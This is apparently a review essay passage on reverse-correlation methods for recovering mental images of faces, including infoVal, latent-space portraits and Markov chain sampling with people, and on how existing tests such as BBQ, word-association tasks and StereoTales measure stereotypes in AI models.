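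Some researchers who still use group images defend them with a pixel-by-pixel comparison. *The Neglected C* did this on the grounds that random differences between images would be unlikely to match both the predictions and the ratings. The differences matched in two of its three studies and less well in the third, and a meta-analysis of all three supported the predictions. This is a reasonable check, but pixel correlations are easy to over-interpret. An image has 262,144 pixels, so a test that treats them as independent would count a correlation of 0.004 as significant. Yet two images made by random clicking typically correlate at around ±0.07, because a few broad patches of light and dark account for much of the noise.

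*How do people perceive listeners?* defends using group images. In that study, 385 people rated one image of a good listener and one of a bad listener. The paper argued that numerous studies had found the same effects with group images as with subgroup images, which average a few participants at a time. That is good evidence for the findings in those studies, but weaker evidence for a new finding that nobody has checked with subgroup images. Effects that disappeared in subgroup images may also have been harder to publish.

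Some evidence also comes from a comparison where no difference should appear. *Visualising mental representations* describes a study in which German participants' image of a European looked more German than Portuguese, while Portuguese participants' image showed the reverse. When new participants from both countries pictured an Australian, the images did not differ. This is the right kind of control, but a single null result is weak evidence that false positives are rare. Even if the false-positive rate were 38%, a comparison with no real difference would come out null 62% of the time.

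### Rating each person's image separately

As a remedy, Cone and colleagues recommend having raters judge each participant's image individually. The analysis can then treat the participants as the sample and count chance differences between their images as error. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, a study of how people picture autistic men and women, did this with 527 images and 573 raters, and printed the group averages only for illustration.

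An individual image, made from one person's 300 trials, is far blurrier than an average over 100 people, so raters see a weaker version of any pattern it contains. In the study of Arab and American faces, the gap between individual images was less than a third of the gap between group images. Random noise doesn't favour either condition in the long run, so using individual images mostly replaces false positives with missed effects. That seems worthwhile when the aim is to discover stereotypes nobody has predicted, because researchers then have little else to warn them that a finding is false.

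Subgroup images are a compromise between individual images and a single average of all participants. If 500 participants form 50 random groups of ten, each group's image has about a third of the noise of an individual image, and there are still 50 images to compare. Raters also judge 50 faces instead of 500.

### Measuring whether an image contains any signal

Ratings can't show whether an image came from random clicking, so Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't need raters, called infoVal (short for informational value). Random choices mostly cancel out, so a consistent participant's average noise pattern should be stronger than a random clicker's before any rescaling.

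The strength of the pattern is its length as a vector. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the values of the pixels in the averaged noise, the length is

x = √(p₁² + p₂² + … ).

The software then simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random from the same pairs, and computes the length of each one's average. The score compares the real length with these simulated ones:

infoVal = (x − median of simulated lengths) / (1.4826 × MAD)

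MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the simulated lengths and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the lengths follow a bell curve. The score therefore works like a z-score, and in the paper anything above 1.96 counts as evidence of signal.

*Quantifying the informational value of classification images* tested its measure on simulated participants who completed 1,000 trials. On some trials the participant chose the brighter of two noise patterns, and on the rest it chose at random. The published results were slightly wrong because the code left out the formula's constant of 1.4826 and calculated length differently. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, reran the simulation with both the code's calculation and the formula's.

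| Share of random responses | Images above 1.96, correct formula | Images above 1.96, original code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| 75% | 30.2% | 55.3% |
| 87.5% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

With the correct formula, the measure hardly ever classifies random clicking as signal, but it also misses more real signal than the original paper suggested. Someone who answers meaningfully on a quarter of 1,000 trials has only a 30% chance of passing. The developer of the standard software accepted the correction.

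The error also affects results from real people. Brinkman and colleagues had 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online complete 1,000 trials each, choosing the more male or the more female face. The average scores were 3.9 in the laboratory and 2.9 online. Dividing by 1.4826, which removes most of the error, lowers them to about 2.6 and 2.0. The corrected online average is right at the threshold, even though gender is one of the easiest categories and each person completed more than three times as many trials as many stereotype studies use. This makes the low scores in the six-country study of "a typical person" seem less surprising.

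The scores do track the quality of the images. Images with higher scores looked more masculine or feminine to raters, as intended, and were closer to other images of the same sex. Among 67 people who repeated the task a few days later, those with higher scores produced more similar images the second time. Very fast responders, with median times below 750 milliseconds, tended to score low. The missing constant doesn't affect these correlations, because dividing every score by the same number leaves them unchanged.

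But infoVal only measures consistency. The simulated participants who scored well had no face in mind and simply picked the brighter noise. A real person who is asked for scientists and always picks the more cheerful face, or the one with sharper eyes, will also pass. The score uses the length of the pattern and ignores its direction, so it can't show that the signal is the stereotype the researcher is looking for.

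A low score also doesn't prove that the participant had no picture in mind. InfoVal counts pixels, and one patch in the coarsest layer of noise covers 256 times as many pixels as one in the finest layer. A participant who relies on small details, such as the corners of the eyes, can be very consistent and still score close to zero.

To show that the method recovers a particular association, researchers need to know the association beforehand. *Visualising mental representations* describes such an experiment by Dotsch, Wigboldus and van Knippenberg. They invented a "Group X" and taught some participants that its members behaved in trustworthy ways and others that they behaved like criminals. All participants saw the same noisy faces during the lesson. When they later picked faces that looked like Group X, the images from participants taught about trustworthy behaviour looked more trustworthy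 and less criminal than those from the other participants. This is probably the best evidence against the charge that the method only finds what raters read into the images, although an association taught just before the task may be easier to recover than a stereotype learned over years.

### More trials or more faces per trial

Researchers have not agreed on how many trials make an image reliable. In *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, Duwell and Greenberg say that versions of the method used to study basic vision often need 5,000 to 10,000 trials. They try to reduce this number by matching the noise to the level of detail in the base image.

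At the other extreme, *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* (Lick, Carpinella and colleagues, 2013) concludes that 100 trials can be enough. In the study, 36 students picked the more female of two noisy bodies, seen from behind, up to 700 times. Other people then rated images based on the first 100, 300, 500 or 700 trials. The result is plausible for this task because waists and hips are broad shapes that people largely agree on. If a template lies entirely in the 60 coarsest noise parameters, 100 trials can recover it with a correlation of about 0.72. The result does not show that 100 trials would be enough for other templates, such as the face of an atheist.

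Researchers often choose the number of trials by watching the image as they add trials and stopping when it no longer changes much. This test is nearly worthless on its own, because an average stabilizes even when the responses are random. With random responses, the image after n of N trials has an expected correlation of about √(n/N) with the final image. The correlation is 0.71 halfway through, 0.9 after 81% of the trials, and exactly 1 at the end, when the final image is compared with itself. The manual for the standard software, by Dotsch, now warns that this final value is "self-consistency, not evidence of convergence".

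*Reverse correlation images and real faces* (Ueda, 2025) avoided the problem by comparing the images with an independent standard, the real faces that participants had memorised. Participants picked the noisy faces that looked more like the one they had memorised, and a face-recognition model measured how similar the resulting image was to the original. The similarity became stable after about 200 trials, but the model could not always identify which face a group had memorised, so an image can stop changing well before it is accurate.

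Extra trials can make a signal harder to detect if participants get tired. Brinkman and colleagues imagine a participant who answers carefully for 150 trials and then clicks at random. In a 300-trial task, half of the answers are careful, and infoVal almost always detects the signal. In a 500-trial task, the same 150 answers are mixed with 350 random ones, and the chance of detection falls to about 74%. Both figures come from the original code, so the true ones are lower, but the comparison still makes sense.

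Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt's alternative, the Brief-RC, shows 12 or 20 noisy faces at once instead of two. Participants shown only two faces often have to guess because neither looks right, and a set of 12 is more likely to include one that does. For a flawless judge, the best of 12 independent patterns matches the template about twice as well as the better of an inverse pair (1.63 against 0.80 standard deviations). After 300 trials with 4,092 parameters, the expected correlation with the true template is 0.40 with 12 faces, compared with 0.21 with two.

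They tested the Brief-RC by asking Americans to pick Chinese-looking faces. In the first experiment, which gave every method the same total number of faces, the Brief-RC images were as good as the traditional ones. In the second, which also compared the methods at equal numbers of trials and equal task length, the Brief-RC images were better. A flawless judge would do slightly worse per face with the Brief-RC, because each trial provides as much signal as about four traditional trials but uses six times as many faces. Real people may therefore do better with it largely because they finish sooner.

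Schmitz and colleagues picked this category because they expected Americans to share a fairly clear picture of it. The raters judged only how Chinese the images looked. The experiments show that the Brief-RC gives a clearer image of something participants already agree on, but not whether it would make unexpected findings more reliable.

### Finding the careless participants

Another approach is to look for bad data before averaging. Kevane and Koopmann-Holm (2021) developed checks for this in *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* and applied them to 12 studies with five base faces. Participants came from Burkina Faso, China, the Netherlands and the United States, and one sample was international.

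Some checks use the order of the trials, since a person who starts carefully may stop paying attention later. Others detect runs, in which someone presses the same key many times in a row. In 300 coin flips the longest run is usually about eight or nine, so a run of 30 almost certainly means that the person has stopped looking. Further checks measure agreement between raters and flag pairs in which the two faces differ too little to give anyone a reason to choose. A later analysis compares individual images from likely compliers with those from likely non-compliers, and images from pairs with more contrast with those from pairs with less.

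Runs of the same key press can make results look reliable. In the experiment by Brinkman and colleagues, the inverse pattern was always on the right. A participant who always pressed the left key would therefore have chosen every original pattern, and their image would have been the average of all the originals. Anyone else who did this with the same pairs would have produced an identical image, and so would the same person a week later. Agreement between people or between sessions is therefore weak evidence unless the pairs are new or the sides are shuffled. InfoVal would usually be low for this participant, because the average of all the originals normally has no larger a norm than an image produced by random clicking.

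Filtering can also produce a false finding from good data if a researcher tries several rules for excluding people and keeps the one that gives the clearest image. The rules therefore need to be set before anyone sees the images.

### Careful answers that still mislead

The errors described so far come from noise, which more data would eventually remove. But an experiment with attentive participants and unlimited trials could still give a misleading result.

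One reason is the base image. *Visualising mental representations* notes that the noise method has had little success in recovering the faces of particular individuals unless the base already resembled them. Most studies compare conditions that share a base, so the base alone cannot make the banker look colder than the farmer, but it does affect which differences can emerge. If people picture bankers and farmers mainly with different hair, and the noise can barely change the hair of the base face, the results will show whatever minor difference is left.

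The assumption of a single linear template is harder to check, because a judge who pictures scientists in two different ways can choose consistently and pass the infoVal test even though the resulting image blends the two. Lick and colleagues concede that the images don't necessarily show the prototype of a category, but maintain that they give some indication of the features people use. This weaker claim is reasonable.

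A direct test would show each pair twice to measure how often people repeat their own choices, then use the classification image to predict their choices on pairs left out of the average. If someone repeats 90% of their choices but the image predicts only 60%, much of what drives those choices is neither random nor captured by a single template. The test takes thousands of trials, because an image averaged from too few is noisy and would predict badly even if a single template did drive the choices. This makes the test more practical with an AI model than with a student.

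Averaging over people who hold different pictures also produces a blend. InfoVal helps to separate disagreement from carelessness, as Brinkman and colleagues point out. Individual images that score well but look different from one another suggest that people hold different pictures. If all the images score near zero, there is no way to tell what anyone pictured.

The last difficulty is that raters have stereotypes too. Their judgements also depend on context, and Brinkman and colleagues note that raters will score an image of a man differently if the other images are of women. *Visualising mental representations* suggests replacing raters with a second task in which people pick trustworthy faces, and then measuring how closely the image of, say, a Moroccan correlates with the resulting image of trustworthiness. This comparison is objective in that a computer does it, but the image of trustworthiness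 also comes from people's choices. If those people pick lighter-skinned faces, any image with darker skin will count as less trustworthy, whatever the people whose choices produced it thought about the group's character.

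## Realistic faces and adaptive sampling with people

Noise images are blurry, and an experimenter who generates all the noise in advance can't use a participant's earlier choices to select later images. By the 300th pair it may be obvious that someone pictures bankers as stern older men, but that pair will be as random as the first. Newer methods replace the noise with realistic faces from an image generator, or use each choice to decide what to show next, both of which also suit AI judges.

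### Sorting faces from a latent space

An image generator such as StyleGAN2 turns a list of numbers into a picture. Each possible list is a point in its latent space, and nearby points usually produce similar pictures. The version that psychologists use was trained on portrait photographs, so changing the numbers at random produces different people rather than different patterns of specks.

In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov used this space for reverse correlation. They first found the points for 2,484 photographs of neutral faces. To make each stimulus, they averaged the points for ten random faces from this set and added a little Gaussian noise. Participants saw 300 of the resulting faces one at a time and sorted each as, for example, trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither. Later experiments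 used up to 1,000 faces.

StyleGAN2 describes each face with 18 × 512 numbers, or 9,216 in total. Let A be the average of these numbers over the faces that a participant put in the target category, B the average for the opposite category, and N the average for "neither". The participant's portrait of the target is then

M = N + C · (A − B)

where C sets the intensity. At C = 0 the portrait is simply the participant's neutral face. Positive values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the target from its opposite, and negative values give a portrait of the opposite. The subtraction is the same as in noise tasks that show one image at a time, but the result is a point in latent space, which the generator can draw as a sharp photograph.

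The first experiment had 11 participants, but the analysis excluded one who called every face trustworthy. At the highest intensity, portraits of a masculine face correlated at 0.84 across participants, while portraits of a trustworthy face correlated at only 0.54 and differed in age and sex. Toothy smiles appeared at extreme intensities although every stimulus had a neutral expression, presumably because the formula multiplies even a faint resemblance to a smile.

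### Personal taste or leftover noise

A latent-space portrait looks like a photograph even if the participant sorted the faces at random, so it lacks the blur that would show viewers the result is uncertain. If a participant put 150 faces in each category by flipping a coin, the two averages would typically differ in any direction of the latent space by √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 0.115 times the spread of the stimuli. Multiplying by C = 8, the highest intensity in the first experiment, raises this to 0.92. The portrait would then differ from the neutral face about as much as a typical stimulus differs from the average one, and the generator would draw an ordinary-looking person with a definite age, sex and expression.

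The trustworthy faces could therefore vary between participants because people have different tastes or because they sorted inconsistently. In *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov report several checks from four larger experiments. In the first, the average correlation between a participant's repeated judgements was 0.69 for masculinity but only 0.42 for trustworthiness, even after exclusions, so some of the extra variety in the trustworthy portraits must be noise.

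Albohn and colleagues also tested whether participants who responded inconsistently had more unusual portraits. In the first experiment, this was true for masculinity but not for trustworthiness, which they took as a sign that the differences in trustworthy faces were genuine. But in the three later experiments, the link appeared for complex judgements too.

A better check is to have people rate faces made from their own portraits and from other people's. If a portrait is only noise, it should predict its owner's ratings no better than anyone else's. In the second experiment, participants rated faces at intensities from −6 to +6. The table shows how many points the average rating rose with each step of intensity.

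| Judgement | Raters | Own portrait | Other people's portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Masculinity | 33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Attractiveness | 24 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Familiarity | 19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

For age and masculinity, people's own portraits and other people's portraits did not differ reliably in how well they worked. For attractiveness, people's own portraits worked clearly better, as they did again in the third experiment. Other people's portraits had almost no effect on how familiar a face seemed. Todorov, Oh and colleagues report in *Face evaluation* that people's own models also predict their judgements of trustworthiness better than other people's models do.

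The samples are small, but this is stronger evidence about individuals than most noise studies provide, because the same person makes the portrait and rates it. However, the comparisons leave out the direct questions that the McGill team recommended, and someone who finds a certain kind of face attractive might well have been able to describe it if asked.

The fourth experiment shows how much the wording of the category matters. Participants sorted faces by whether they would trust the person to fix their car, watch their child or invest their money, and 221 people rated the results. Each step towards the trusted babysitter raised ratings of trust with a child by 0.58 points, while each step towards the trusted mechanic lowered those ratings by 0.39. An experiment that asked only for "trustworthy" faces would have blended these pictures. Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* reports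 that people largely agreed on who looked right for a given task.

Albohn and colleagues recommend at least 300 faces, because portraits changed little after the first 300 or 400 of 1,000 trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every portrait includes the neutral average, which keeps the portrait steady. The difference A − B kept moving towards its final value through all 1,000 trials.

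### Shared stereotypes and clusters of people

Because the portraits are directions in a common space, researchers can compare them with other directions without recruiting raters. Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues (2026) did this in a conference poster, *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations*. Each of their 420 participants read a description of bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, major depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), then sorted 300 faces by whether the person looked as if they had that disorder. The researchers compared the resulting directions with existing models of how people judge traits from faces.

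For all four conditions, the imagined face looked less healthy, less trustworthy, less attractive and more masculine. The PTSD face also looked older, more dominant and darker-skinned. The differences in health, trustworthiness and attractiveness may be a single finding, since Todorov and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a stand-in for whether a face looks generally good or bad. A face that looks slightly miserable would probably score lower on all three.

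The researchers had expected people with more stigmatising beliefs to produce different faces, but scores on a stigma questionnaire were not systematically linked to the portraits. This fits the studies of Arabs and of poor people, although noise in individual portraits would also weaken any link.

Researchers usually choose a trait, such as stigma or political ideology, and compare the images of people who score high and low on it. In *Mapping varied mental representations*, Martinez and Todorov instead grouped participants by their responses, then looked for what the members of each group had in common. They used the older noise task, with an averaged male face as the base, and asked 1,002 people, nearly all in California or Texas, to pick the face that looked more like an "undocumented immigrant" or an "illegal immigrant" in each of 300 pairs. An algorithm then grouped participants whose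 noise patterns were similar.

They focused on a solution with five clusters. The largest, with 38% of participants, had a dark-skinned face that raters found somewhat dangerous (5.8 on a scale from 1 to 9). The next, with 22%, had a lighter-skinned face that raters found much less dangerous (3.8) and very American (7.0). Averaging across all participants produced a face like the largest cluster's, so a conventional study would have missed the lighter-skinned one. Neither the label, attitudes to immigration, nor political party made a reliable difference.

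This shows how an average can hide disagreement, but it is weak evidence that these five pictures exist. A clustering algorithm will find groups even in random noise, and the groups will look different because the algorithm puts similar data together. Martinez and Todorov acknowledge this problem. Their models poorly predicted which cluster held-out participants belonged to. Of more than a dozen personal characteristics, only participants' estimates of how many undocumented immigrants lived in their neighbourhood reached significance in the more robust analysis (p = .03). Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many tests. A stronger test would form the clusters from half of each person's trials and check whether they reappear in the other half.

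Researchers have also extended the approach beyond faces. Vondrick and colleagues asked about one category at a time, but in a 2024 experiment participants wrote down whatever they saw in pictures built from random neural-network features. A computer then related the words to the features. It represented the words by their meaning, so answers of "tree" also helped to reconstruct "forest". For 270 of 350 reconstructed pictures, new participants matched the picture to the right word more often than chance. The reconstructions based on people's answers did not come from the network's features alone, because they differed reliably from reconstructions based on the network's own labels for the same pictures.

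### Letting each choice determine the next stimulus

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) used a participant's choices as one step of a statistical algorithm. The participant sees the current stimulus beside a randomly altered version of it and picks the one that fits the category better. The chosen version becomes the current stimulus, and the process repeats. The sequence of current stimuli, called a chain, gradually moves towards examples that fit the category and then continues to move among them.

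If the choices follow a particular rule, the chain does more than find one good example. Write ℓ(x) for how well stimulus x fits the category in the judge's view. The rule is that a proposal x* replaces the current stimulus x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x)))).

Statisticians call this the Barker rule. In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) point out that psychologists already used an equivalent formula, the Luce choice rule, to describe how people choose between two options. If the computer is equally likely to propose a change and its reverse, a long chain visits each stimulus in proportion to exp(ℓ(x)). This distribution is the judge's recovered prior for the category.

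Suppose a single slider runs from a stern face at 0 to a smiling face at 1, and fit to "trustworthy" rises steadily by 2 from one end to the other, so ℓ(x) = 2x. The judge picks the smiling face over the stern one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88% of the time. The chain is therefore 7.4 times as likely to accept a proposed move from the stern end to the smiling end as the reverse. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the chain is near the smiling end 7.4 times as often as near the stern end.

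The samples follow a density proportional to e²ˣ. Half of them lie below the point where

(e²ˣ − 1) / (e² − 1) = 1/2,

which gives x ≈ 0.72. About 21% of the samples fall in the top tenth of the slider and 3.5% in the bottom tenth. A judge with no preference would have a median of 0.5. The chain therefore gives the researcher an estimate of how strongly the judge expects a smile and how much variation it accepts, while a classification image mainly gives a direction.

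This estimate also depends on how consistent the judge is. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) derive the rule in *Gibbs Sampling with People* by assuming that the judge's impression of each stimulus includes some random error and that the judge picks whichever seems better at that moment. Halving the errors doubles the effective difference in fit from 2 to 4 and moves the median to 0.83, although the judge likes smiles no more than before. With no errors, the chain would move to the point of best fit and stay there. A more extreme recovered prior can therefore reflect a stronger stereotype or just a more consistent judge.

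Sanborn and colleagues first tested the method on categories they had taught participants, so they knew what the chains should recover. They then used it to sample the shapes people associate with giraffes, horses, dogs and cats. The samples can form more than one group, so if people picture a scientist in two different ways, the method can show both instead of blending them.

In practice, a chain may never get from one group to the other. If the faces in between fit worse by 5, the judge accepts a step into that region only 0.7% of the time. Researchers therefore start several chains in different places, which takes more trials. Yan, Chater and colleagues consider the standard procedure too slow for studying individuals and add a generative model to guide it (*Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect*). Hsu, Martin and colleagues adapted the method to databases of existing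 images, so it needs no generator (*Identifying category representations for complex stimuli*, 2019).

### Moving a slider instead of choosing

A choice between two images gives at most one bit of information. Harrison and colleagues get more from each trial by giving the participant a slider. The slider changes one feature of a face while the others stay fixed, and the participant stops where the face looks most trustworthy. The computer keeps that setting and moves to the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, because the most trustworthy amount of smiling may depend on the age of the face.

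This is called Gibbs sampling. In theory, the participant stops at each position with a probability proportional to exp(ℓ). In the smiling example, a single slider movement would be a draw from the whole distribution, whose median is 0.72, while a chain of choices might need dozens of trials before its starting point no longer affected the results.

Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods on colours, using words such as "lavender" and "sunset". New raters thought the slider colours matched the words better, and the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for slider trials taking longer. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step improved the matches further. Averaging also reduces random error, so the chain moves closer to a single best example and shows less of the variation that people would accept.

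For faces, the researchers took the ten directions in StyleGAN's latent space along which faces vary most and made each one a slider. A group of 293 Americans adjusted the sliders for six adjectives, including "intelligent" and "trustworthy", and the researchers averaged five people's responses at each step. One pass through the ten sliders, or 50 responses, was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches.

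It is less certain whether the samples follow the judge's prior. Sanborn and colleagues note that the Luce rule describes choices between two options well but does not seem to extend to larger sets. A slider offers many positions, so the rule may not hold there. The ratings show that the method finds good examples, but not that it recovers the right distribution. Neither method requires a human judge, and *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) applies both to GPT-4.

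### What the generator can draw

Realistic stimuli contain only what the generator can produce. For example, a face generator cannot show a scientist's lab coat. Todorov, Uddenberg and Albohn (2023), in *Generative models for visualizing idiosyncratic impressions*, call the variation in the stimuli the most important constraint on these methods.

The generator's average face causes a problem that is fairly easy to handle. StyleGAN2 mostly produces smiling people, and Albohn and colleagues found that too many smiling stimuli led to smiling portraits, so they began with photographs of neutral faces. For later experiments they retrained the generator on 47,724 neutral faces. If a judge ignores smiles, smiles should be equally common in A and B and cancel in the subtraction, but they remain in N. So the difference A − B is safer to interpret than the finished portrait.

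Correlated features are harder to deal with. Suppose half of the faces are young, and 70% of the young faces but 30% of the older ones are women. A judge who sorts purely by age will put mostly women in the "youthful" category and mostly men in its opposite. The subtraction preserves this difference, so the portrait of a youthful person will look female even though the judge ignored gender.

In the notation used for noise images, the difference between the averages points along Σw instead of the template w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Regression can estimate each feature's weight separately, but ordinary regression needs more stimuli than features. A study with ten sliders can easily meet that requirement, but one with 300 faces, each described by 9,216 numbers, cannot.

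Adaptive sampling has a similar problem. Suppose that 90% of the possible slider settings produce light-skinned faces and 10% produce dark-skinned ones, and that the judge picks dark-skinned faces over light-skinned ones 88% of the time. This preference multiplies the weight of the dark-skinned faces by 7.4, from 0.10 to 0.74, against 0.90 for the light-skinned ones, so about 55% of the samples will still be light-skinned. A researcher who looked only at the samples would wrongly conclude that the judge prefers light-skinned faces.

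Researchers can find out what a judge with no preferences would produce by drawing slider settings at random and counting the features of the resulting faces. Harrison and colleagues had people rate such features and found that StyleGAN's training photographs were already skewed. They think this may have contributed to the many White faces in their results and to the links between some adjectives and gender. They recommend treating findings from such generators as exploratory and checking them in experiments that don't use the generator.

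Even with a balanced set of faces, one number in the latent space can change several visible features at once, a problem called entanglement. If the same number makes a face older and thins its hair, neither regression on the latent numbers nor a separate slider for each number can show which change the judge responded to. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* instead uses a 3D model of the face, which lets researchers control individual features precisely. If the model includes hair, researchers can separate a judge's preference for older faces from a preference for thin hair.

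## What existing bias tests of AI models detect and what they can miss

There are simpler ways than reverse correlation to test whether an AI model reproduces stereotypes. Researchers can ask the model directly, have it match words to groups, count who appears in its stories, or show it faces that differ in one respect. Most of these tests are quick to run, and none produces a blurry portrait that someone has to interpret, as reverse correlation does. They already detect a lot, and reverse correlation is worth the extra work only if it detects something they miss.

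### Direct questions

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a standard benchmark. Many of its questions are about people from two groups and don't include enough information to answer. For example, a young man and an old man are standing outside a phone shop, and the question is which of them is bad with technology. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype.

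Leading models now rarely make this mistake. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly, wrote about different social groups in a similar tone, and treated them almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a BBQ score of 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still included BBQ in its bias evaluations in mid-2026, although a benchmark can't separate models that all score close to 100%.

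A high score on BBQ is good news for people who ask a model this kind of question, but it is weaker evidence about what the model associates with old men, because BBQ lets the model abstain. A model can get every ambiguous question right by choosing "not enough info", regardless of what it would guess if it had to. The two-image task and the tests that psychologists have adapted for language models don't let the model abstain.

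### Indirect tests from psychology

Bai and colleagues built a word association test modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words and two labels, and the model must write one of the labels after each word. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

The score adds up the share of words in each half of the list that received the stereotypical label, then subtracts 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In another example, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", which gives

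5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

Labelling 14 words at random gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.27 on this scale, so a single answer is weak evidence of bias. But the researchers collected 33,600 answers from eight models and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, with the largest effects for race.

The second test measures bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". The decisions were less biased than the word associations, with an average bias of about 0.22 standard deviations compared with 0.42. These figures come from dividing the reported t-statistics by the square root of the sample size.

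The words "black" and "white" are a weak point because they are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Alignment cut the model's agreement with explicit racist associations from 49.6% to 8.1%. In a word-association task, however, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

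When the prompt said that the words were colours, the aligned model's figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5%, a bias in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, which does not trigger the safeguards it has learned for race. To test this, they replaced a smaller Llama model's internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, and the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

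This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, but it also makes the headline result harder to interpret. If the model treats "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with Black people. Using faces avoids this ambiguity, but a model may still answer differently once it detects that a task is about race, even if nobody has said so.

Models don't always answer carefully when a text contains a name. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found, across 19 models and more than four million judgements, that names and other identity cues within a text shifted the models' ratings of it in line with racial stereotypes. The models were asked to rate the text, and the name was incidental, which is probably closer to how bias enters everyday use than a test that gives a model a list of words and two labels.

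Scores on the word test also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
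| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude row is more informative because it compares one model with reasoning on and off. The model's score fell by more than two thirds while its weights stayed the same, so the score can't be a fixed property of the model.

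Reasoning didn't weaken every kind of association. Apsel and Jones found no comparable reduction for words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things. Among the social stereotypes, links between race and guilt weakened the most, while those for skin tone and body weight hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because words like "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. Reasoning plausibly helps when the model can identify an association as a stereotype. Reverse correlation studies of models should therefore report whether reasoning was on, and preferably test both settings.

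All of these tests start with a known stereotype. Bai and colleagues reasonably took theirs from decades of research on human prejudice, but the word test can only measure the associations on its list.

### Counting what models write

*StereoTales* comes closer to a search. Each prompt specifies one fact about a story's main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model makes up the rest in a story of about 200 words. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated so that the study covered ten languages. The researchers ran every prompt on 23 models and collected about 650,000 stories. Three language models then labeled each story for 19 attributes of the character, including age, religion and job.

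The analysis looks for facts that go together more often than they should. Its main measure is lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

Lift is a trait's rate within a group divided by its rate among all characters. If 10% of all characters are retired but 30% of conservative ones are, the lift is 3. The study found 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Of the 784 that appeared when the researchers pooled all ten languages, a panel of British raters judged 118 harmful. Every model produced at least 20 harmful associations.

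Some of these associations are old stereotypes. In 12 of the 23 models, characters with jobs in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8. Others are less obvious. All 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts and conservatives with retirement, 18 associated progressives with being single, and 16 associated unemployed people with being divorced or separated. A researcher is unlikely to write a benchmark question about whether unemployed people are divorced. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages, so an English-only test would have missed many of them.

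The threshold also hides some associations with common traits. Lift can't exceed 1/P(b), so a trait that more than half of the characters share can never reach 2. Le Jeune and colleagues report that 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women. If the same share holds for stories in which the prompt sets the job, the highest possible lift for "woman" is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, even if every office assistant is a woman. The link from office support work to women passed the threshold in only six models, but it may well exist in more. The test also can't flag a trait that a model gives to nearly every character. If a model made nearly every character heterosexual, heterosexuality would not have a high lift anywhere.

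The list of 19 attributes covers demographics and life circumstances, from literacy to housing, but not personality or appearance. The stories do contain such details, and the researchers released the stories, so someone could still analyze them.

Some methods collect a model's associations without a preset list of traits. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups, then sorted the answers with dictionaries. This is a strong alternative to reverse correlation because the model can name any characteristic and the experiment needs only a short prompt.

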